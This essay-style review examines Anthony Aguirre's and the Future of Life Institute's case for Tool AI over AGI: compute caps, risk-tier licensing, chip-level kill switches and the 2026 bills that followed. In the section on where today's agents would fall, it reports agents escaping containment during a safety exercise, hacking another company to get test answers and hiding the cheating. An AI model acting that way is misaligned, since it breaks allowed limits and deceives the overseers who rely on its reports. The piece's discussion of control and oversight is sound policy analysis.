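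The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer puts humans in the AI's position by imagining the memoirs of people aligned with ants. In the first, the narrator is building a bridge for the colony, hears a cry and runs off to spear an anteater. Conitzer tries several kinds of alignment and finds none that would be a complete success from the ants' point of view. A thought experiment can't settle what engineers will achieve, but this one gives reason to doubt that "aligned" has an obvious meaning between parties as unequal as humans and ants.

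*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AGI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or kill people, and would more probably cooperate with them or keep out of their way. But that conclusion is based on how "mutually-powerful" agents come to coexist, so it would not apply if people were as powerless next to AGI as a fern is next to a person.

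Aguirre's argument doesn't depend on the AI being hostile, though. He grants that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AIs might be good for people to live in, but he objects that it wouldn't belong to them. Someone who cares only about how well people live could reasonably be unconcerned by this. Aguirre even allows that humanity might one day hand control to machines, provided that it understood them first and made the choice together. He objects most to a few companies making that choice for everyone.

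### Tool AI

On the essay's website, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the essay and summarized it in three points: creating AGI is suicidal, people are doing it for the benefits, and they can have the benefits without it. For the third point to hold, Tool AI has to provide those benefits.

The mildest examples are an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo, each strong in at most one of the three properties. More powerful tools include expert systems with a narrow job, general systems at ordinary human level, and "oracles" that answer questions but don't act. Aguirre would also combine narrow components and ordinary software into larger systems, so that only the whole was both general and highly capable, and people could follow what the parts were doing. Such tools can still be dangerous, and he compares them to a chainsaw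 and AGI to a pet tiger.

Stopping short of AGI would still allow systems that are superhuman at one task, and these can take relatively little computation. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of what went into GPT-4. Aguirre also cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then crash once machines can do too many of them. On that model, stopping short of AGI would keep the productivity gains and avoid the crash in wages.

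Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would come later. He still thinks waiting is better because almost everyone could enjoy the rewards once AGI was safe. That excludes the people who would die of those diseases in the meantime. Aguirre acknowledges that the delay would do real harm but doesn't try to estimate how much, which is a gap in an argument that depends on weighing risks against benefits.

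Tools must also stay under "meaningful human control". The 2025 essay defines this as keeping people central to important decisions and having the system's makers guarantee limits on what it can do when it acts alone. A guarantee consists of a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aguirre hopes mathematical proof can supply that reason, but proof currently works only for short programs and simple properties. In *Control Inversion* he lists five requirements: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

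Most of today's language models would fail the first of these, because Aguirre describes their inner workings as inscrutable. The later standard, if applied strictly, rules out some products he counts as tools.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* asks for both "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI. Engineers can't supply the authority. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes technical control, which exists if someone could stop a system, from institutional control, which exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A hospital might be able to switch off its AI but have no way to treat patients without it.

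### Whether the distinction survives AI agents

In a note on Tool AI, Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable intelligence that nobody can easily make autonomous. A large increase in generality, intelligence or autonomy tends to raise the other two. He suggests deliberately training models to be poor at planning, or training oracles to avoid questions about what to do. Companies have done the opposite, and in 2026 the leading ones sell general models as agents that write software and operate other programs by themselves.

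The best of these agents pass the appendix's tests for all three properties. They carry out long tasks alone, over a wide range of work, often at expert level. But they are not yet "full" AGI in Aguirre's other sense, which requires matching the best human experts at nearly everything. The two definitions looked interchangeable in early 2025 because no product met the first but not the second.

The distinction between tools and AGI therefore works poorly for sorting models, but better for describing how people use them. The same model is a tool while a programmer reviews each change, and something else when a firm leaves it running overnight with the company's passwords. Aguirre had already partly allowed for this, since his glossary lists "narrow and controllable agents" among the tools. But a rule about use is much harder to enforce than a rule about what companies may build.

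### The four races

In May 2026 Aguirre widened the argument with the essay series "A Better Path for AI". According to the notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, the races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence can concentrate power and undermine human agency. Three of these clearly develop concerns from the 2025 essay, where Aguirre already worried about addictive content that an AI tailors to a single person. Attachment is new, and the Future of Life Institute podcast returned to it in October 2026 in an episode with the sociologist Sherry Turkle on machines that pursue people's affection.

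The longer list should persuade people who find a runaway AI far-fetched. You can think superintelligence is a fantasy and still object to a chatbot that tries to keep a lonely teenager talking. But that chatbot can be far short of AGI. It may be no more capable than GPT-4, and under the 2025 definition the gates would not block it. To object to it, Aguirre has to consider what a system is for and whether it replaces a friend or colleague. This fits the episode notes, which call for "purpose-built" tools.

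The discussion of what to build instead has also grown longer. Tool AI took up about six minutes of the March 2025 interview, according to the Future of Life Institute's timestamps. In May 2026 it took up thirteen, and Docker and Aguirre spent another fourteen on what makes AI "pro-human" and who is accountable for agents.

A launch text for the series, posted on the blog of one of the Declaration's signatories (Donline, 2026), describes a framework that ties autonomy to responsibility, meant to give companies a market reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents. This suits the agents of 2026 better than a gate does, because it can apply to the firm that left the agent running overnight as well as to the model's maker. But it works only if someone can still hold the firm to account afterwards. Aguirre doesn't expect that to be possible with superintelligence, and the series keeps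 a hard limit there.

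## How the limits would work, and how FLI tries to win them

Aguirre would enforce that hard limit by rationing computation. Training a powerful general AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which are scarce, expensive and easy to count, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders in seconds. He compares the chips to enriched uranium. The plan measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and its speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Aguirre presents the plan as his personal opinion, compatible with FLI's official position but not a statement of it.

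### Four measures and their numbers

The plan starts by requiring developers to tell a regulator how much computation goes into training and running any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. In early 2025, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that speed, as could 100 of the newer B200s, which cost about $5 million in total. At first, quarterly good-faith estimates would be enough. Later, each output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it.

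The caps are a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP/s in operation. A cluster running at the top permitted speed would use up the whole allowance in

10²⁷ / 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. Aguirre set the total above anything that companies had trained by March 2025. The public record doesn't show whether a model has passed it since, because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. If one has, the cap would mean withdrawing a working product, and Aguirre himself warns that it is extremely hard to take back a system once people are using it.

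A cap's effectiveness depends on how computation is counted. For each output, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed it, including the training and running of any other AI that supplied input. A small model trained on a large model's answers therefore inherits the large model's total, so a company couldn't train a large model and sell a small copy as if it had taken less computation. Two exemptions look easier to abuse. Trial models that a person discards don't count, and the count stops wherever a person has made "a significant change to the input". Aguirre doesn't say how much editing is significant.

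Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer would pay for harm whether or not anyone could prove a mistake, as the keeper of a wild animal does. Liability would also be joint and several, so every responsible company would be answerable and they would divide the bill among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order a dangerous project to stop.

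A developer could return to ordinary liability, under which the victim has to prove fault, by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. A developer could also qualify by giving strong guarantees of safety or by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. Aguirre calls these exemptions safe harbours. FLI had opposed a different safe harbour in 2019. Jared Brown, then FLI's adviser on government affairs, explained in the podcast's December 2019 team episode that US housing officials wanted to shield lenders and landlords who used approved algorithms. A bank officer who thought the algorithm had misjudged an applicant would then have had a legal reason to keep quiet. Aguirre's safe harbours don't create that incentive, because they leave ordinary liability in place and reward developers for building less dangerous systems.

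Liability mostly takes effect after harm is done, so Aguirre also proposes licensing by risk tier. In the higher tiers, approval depends on a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that a system's risk stays below a set level.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
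| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus controllability, cybersecurity and a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | Over either compute cap | Banned unless countries agree to lift the cap | Banned on the same terms |

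The limits would ban only RT-4 systems. AGI falls in RT-3, so a developer could still build it after making a strong enough case. Aguirre hopes the burden of proof and the liability would deter companies until they could make AGI trustworthy.

### Verification through the chips

One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips. TSMC manufactures the great majority of the chips, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them. If these companies cooperated, a government wouldn't need to search every server room.

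Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could license a fixed amount of computation and then withhold the next licence, which would switch the model off. It could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips can connect to each other. Timing the messages shows roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed message within a millisecond can't be more than 150 km away, and any delay only makes it seem further away. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need the governor's regular permission to keep computing.

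Aguirre thinks existing chips could support a first version, and points to phones that lock themselves when stolen. The comparison is a little generous, because an AI chip's lock would have to stop the chip's owner, who keeps it in a private building and may have billions of dollars at stake, while a phone's lock mostly has to stop a thief. Aguirre does say robust versions will need new generations of chips. FLI funds research on compute security because, as he told Filan, it would probably come anyway, but much later than he would like.

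### Where today's agents would fall

Aguirre drew up the tiers before the agents of 2026 existed, so their placement here is inferred from his definitions rather than stated by him. The best of these agents belong in RT-3 because they pass the essay's tests for all three properties. Some agents have shown strong autonomy that nobody wanted. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes over a thousand OpenAI agents that escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating.

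Under the RT-3 rules, their developer would have needed approval before training them. The speed cap would not have stopped them. If each of 1,000 agents had its own H100, together they would have run at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1% of the limit. Aguirre admits that compute caps are imprecise and unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless they are quite low. He relies on liability and licensing to prevent it.

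### Longer thinking, better algorithms, cheaper chips

A model that reasons at length before it answers can become more capable without extra training, which seems to defeat a limit on training. Docker and Aguirre discussed this problem for about ten minutes in March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's timestamps. The essay proposes also counting the computation a model does while running. Under the strictest wording, all the computation behind an output, including training, has to stay within 10²⁷ FLOP. A system whose training took 90% of that would have 10²⁶ FLOP left for running, which would last less than 12 days at the highest speed allowed before a person had to intervene. But the appendices apply the 10²⁷ limit to training alone. In that case, only the speed cap would restrain a reasoning model, and it would allow roughly 100,000 H100s to work as one system.

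Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they let developers get the same ability from less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. Suppose the same holds for general AI, and that some dangerous system needs ten times the cap today. It fits under the cap after t years, where

10 / 2.5ᵗ = 1, so t = ln 10 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5.

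Counting from the essay's publication, that is about September 2027. Aguirre concedes that at that rate a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long, so he would let an international agency lower it. To keep limiting AI to the same ability, the agency would have to divide the cap by 2.5 every year. After five years the cap would be near 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the original plan only starts to require reporting. Many ordinary products might be above it by then. Aguirre falls back on the argument that the caps would allow time to develop rules based on risk or capability, which is a more modest claim than "hard limit" suggests.

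Chips also get cheaper. By the essay's figure, the same performance costs about 30% less each year, so a $5 million cluster would cost $500,000 after about six and a half years. This affects enforcement more than the cap itself, because a system for watching a handful of giant companies would gradually come to cover universities and medium-sized firms.

### Who would hold the switch

That weakens Aguirre's reply to the surveillance objection. He says that only a few large companies would face requirements, and that the governor would receive telemetry without direct access to data or models. Outsiders could inspect the monitoring software. If chips were cheap, the governor would still have no direct access, but the requirements might have to cover more than a few large companies.

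He also concedes that, within a country, the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation. He considers that much safer than a government merging with AI companies and taking control of the most powerful AI. He may be right, but the comparison gives a reader who opposes both no reason to accept the scheme. Aguirre told Filan that he worries about governments using AI to spy on people and suppress dissent, and such a government would welcome the power to switch off everyone else's systems remotely. The essay's most useful safeguard, which appears in a footnote, is that chips could require signatures from several governors, so that none of them controls the switch alone.

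In Aguirre's example, the US asks every company that does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any training run above the cap. It warns that it may lift the pause if other countries don't follow. The US, China and any other country that makes advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members get technical help, while export controls keep the best chips from nonmembers.

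This puts pressure on countries that have to buy their chips. A country that can make its own could leave out the locks, so its cooperation depends on what it believes. Aguirre accepts this and says that, at a minimum, the US and China must each decide independently not to build superintelligence. Verification is meant to assure each that the other isn't cheating.

### From a wisdom race to a campaign

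So Aguirre thinks political will is what's missing. He expects it to come from either intense campaigning or a serious AI disaster, and hopes it will be the campaigning. In the meantime, he would start with liability, because legislators can clarify it without detailed technical standards. The EU's AI Act entered into force about three and a half years after it was proposed.

FLI's early work was more academic. In 2015 it funded technical safety research and brought together academics, officials and the heads of AI labs. Aguirre told Filan that in those days they would smile and agree with one another. In the 2019 team episode, Aguirre, who was then leading the work on AI policy, was pleased that bodies such as the OECD were taking principles for AI seriously. Max Tegmark, another FLI founder, said of stopping technology that "it just ain't going to happen". He wanted instead to win a "wisdom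 race", in which people's ability to manage technology grows faster than its power.

FLI has changed since then, but less than that remark suggests. It already believed in forbidding some technologies. In the same episode, FLI staff described their campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, and Tegmark praised the biologist Matthew Meselson for persuading American leaders to ban bioweapons, and the value of drawing a clear moral line. Aguirre told Filan that the turning point was the open letter of early 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, which opposed the major companies' aims more directly than FLI's earlier positions had. FLI now wants mandatory licensing of the most advanced systems, a pause on AGI, and no superintelligence without something like a proof of safety.

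In 2019, Tegmark also advised policy researchers not to despair when politicians ignored them. He said something bad would eventually happen, and leaders would then turn to whatever plan the experts had ready. Aguirre's appendices are well suited to that use because they include thresholds and a timetable.

Aguirre returned to the subject in the May 2026 interview, which had about ten minutes on guardrails and verification and eight on international cooperation. The Future of Life Institute's notes list liability, access limits and external guardrails among his proposals, but don't mention compute. The March 2025 interview had a seven-minute chapter on monitoring training runs. The emphasis may have moved from how much computation a system uses to what people let it do, though chapter titles are weak evidence.

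FLI's current projects fit the diagnosis about political will. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026) lists four recent projects: the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Protect What's Human, the Pro-Human Assembly 2026 and the summer edition of the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on safety. FLI classifies the first three as communications and only the Index as policy and research.

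Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Eight days later, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The two had announced the bill on 3 September, so the event can't have prompted it. An earlier bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, is better evidence of FLI's influence, because its findings quote both the 2023 letter and FLI's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

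### What governments have taken up

Reporting requirements have advanced the furthest. As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the EU has sent information requests to over 30 AI companies. In the US, a 2023 executive order required developers to register models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it.

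No government is known to have capped training compute. The Sanders-Casar bill would come closest. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. That threshold is a hundred times lower than Aguirre's cap, though the pause is temporary. Afterwards, companies would submit plans before development and get approval before release, much as in RT-3.

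The bill's permanent ban depends on abilities instead of operations. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is close to Aguirre's definition of AGI but doesn't require autonomy, so it could forbid the expert "oracles" that Aguirre counts as tools. The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own description, today's leading models already have that capacity. It also objects that the criminal penalties, which go up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

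Aguirre wanted the definition of anything prohibited to be "as crisp as possible". A count of operations is crisp but measures danger poorly. The traits in the bill are much closer to what people fear, but they are much harder for a company or a court to apply.

Some people who want regulation also think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but noted that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, as WilmerHale (2026) notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" against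 AI that designs and builds better AI, which is the runaway Aguirre most wants to prohibit. Casar thinks this narrower bill might attract Republicans.

Licensing by tier has only partial counterparts. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks but requires no licence. In Congress, the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office defines frontier developers, catastrophic risk and "independent verification organizations". Companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. RT-2 also includes outside audits, but a regulator has to approve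 the result before release.

Strict liability for AGI has made less progress. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends no-fault liability to software, including AI, but claimants still have to show that the product was defective. Aguirre's version would remove that requirement.

The international agreement is furthest off. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek one, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi Jinping during the Chinese president's state visit in September. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call also quotes him saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Aguirre needs the US and Chinese governments to give up that belief.
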